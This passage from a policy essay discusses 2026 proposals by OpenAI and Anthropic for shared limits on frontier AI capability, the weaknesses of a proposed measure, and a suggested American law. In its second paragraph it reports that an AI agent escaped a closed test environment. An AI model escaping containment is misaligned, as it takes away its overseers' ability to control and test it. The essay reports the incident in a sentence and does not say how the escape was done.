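AI companies have begun proposing limits of their own. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which it argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A withdrawal clause would be premature until those points are settled.

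OpenAI's reason for wanting shared rules also applies to withdrawal. According to Constantin, the company paused training and testing of its strongest models in September because an AI agent had escaped a closed test environment, and it says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. If one company left a shared limit, the others would face that disadvantage for as long as they stayed.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed shared limits the week before that post, and Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea as common limits that each company would adopt individually. A company can drop such a commitment on its own, without giving notice or handing anything over.

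Kaplan objects to OpenAI's suggested measure, a score of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, because it misses what models learn in later stages. For example, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Kaplan says the limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before its more capable o3. Kaplan also thinks companies could make the score look worse without making the model any weaker. A company that could do that would have no need to withdraw from the agreement, because it could exceed the limit while appearing to respect it.

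*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for an American law, which companies could not opt out of so easily. One is a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for that purpose, and the law would require 60 to 90 days. Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, but he considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. An American law would bind American companies, but Congress could repeal it, and it would not apply to China.
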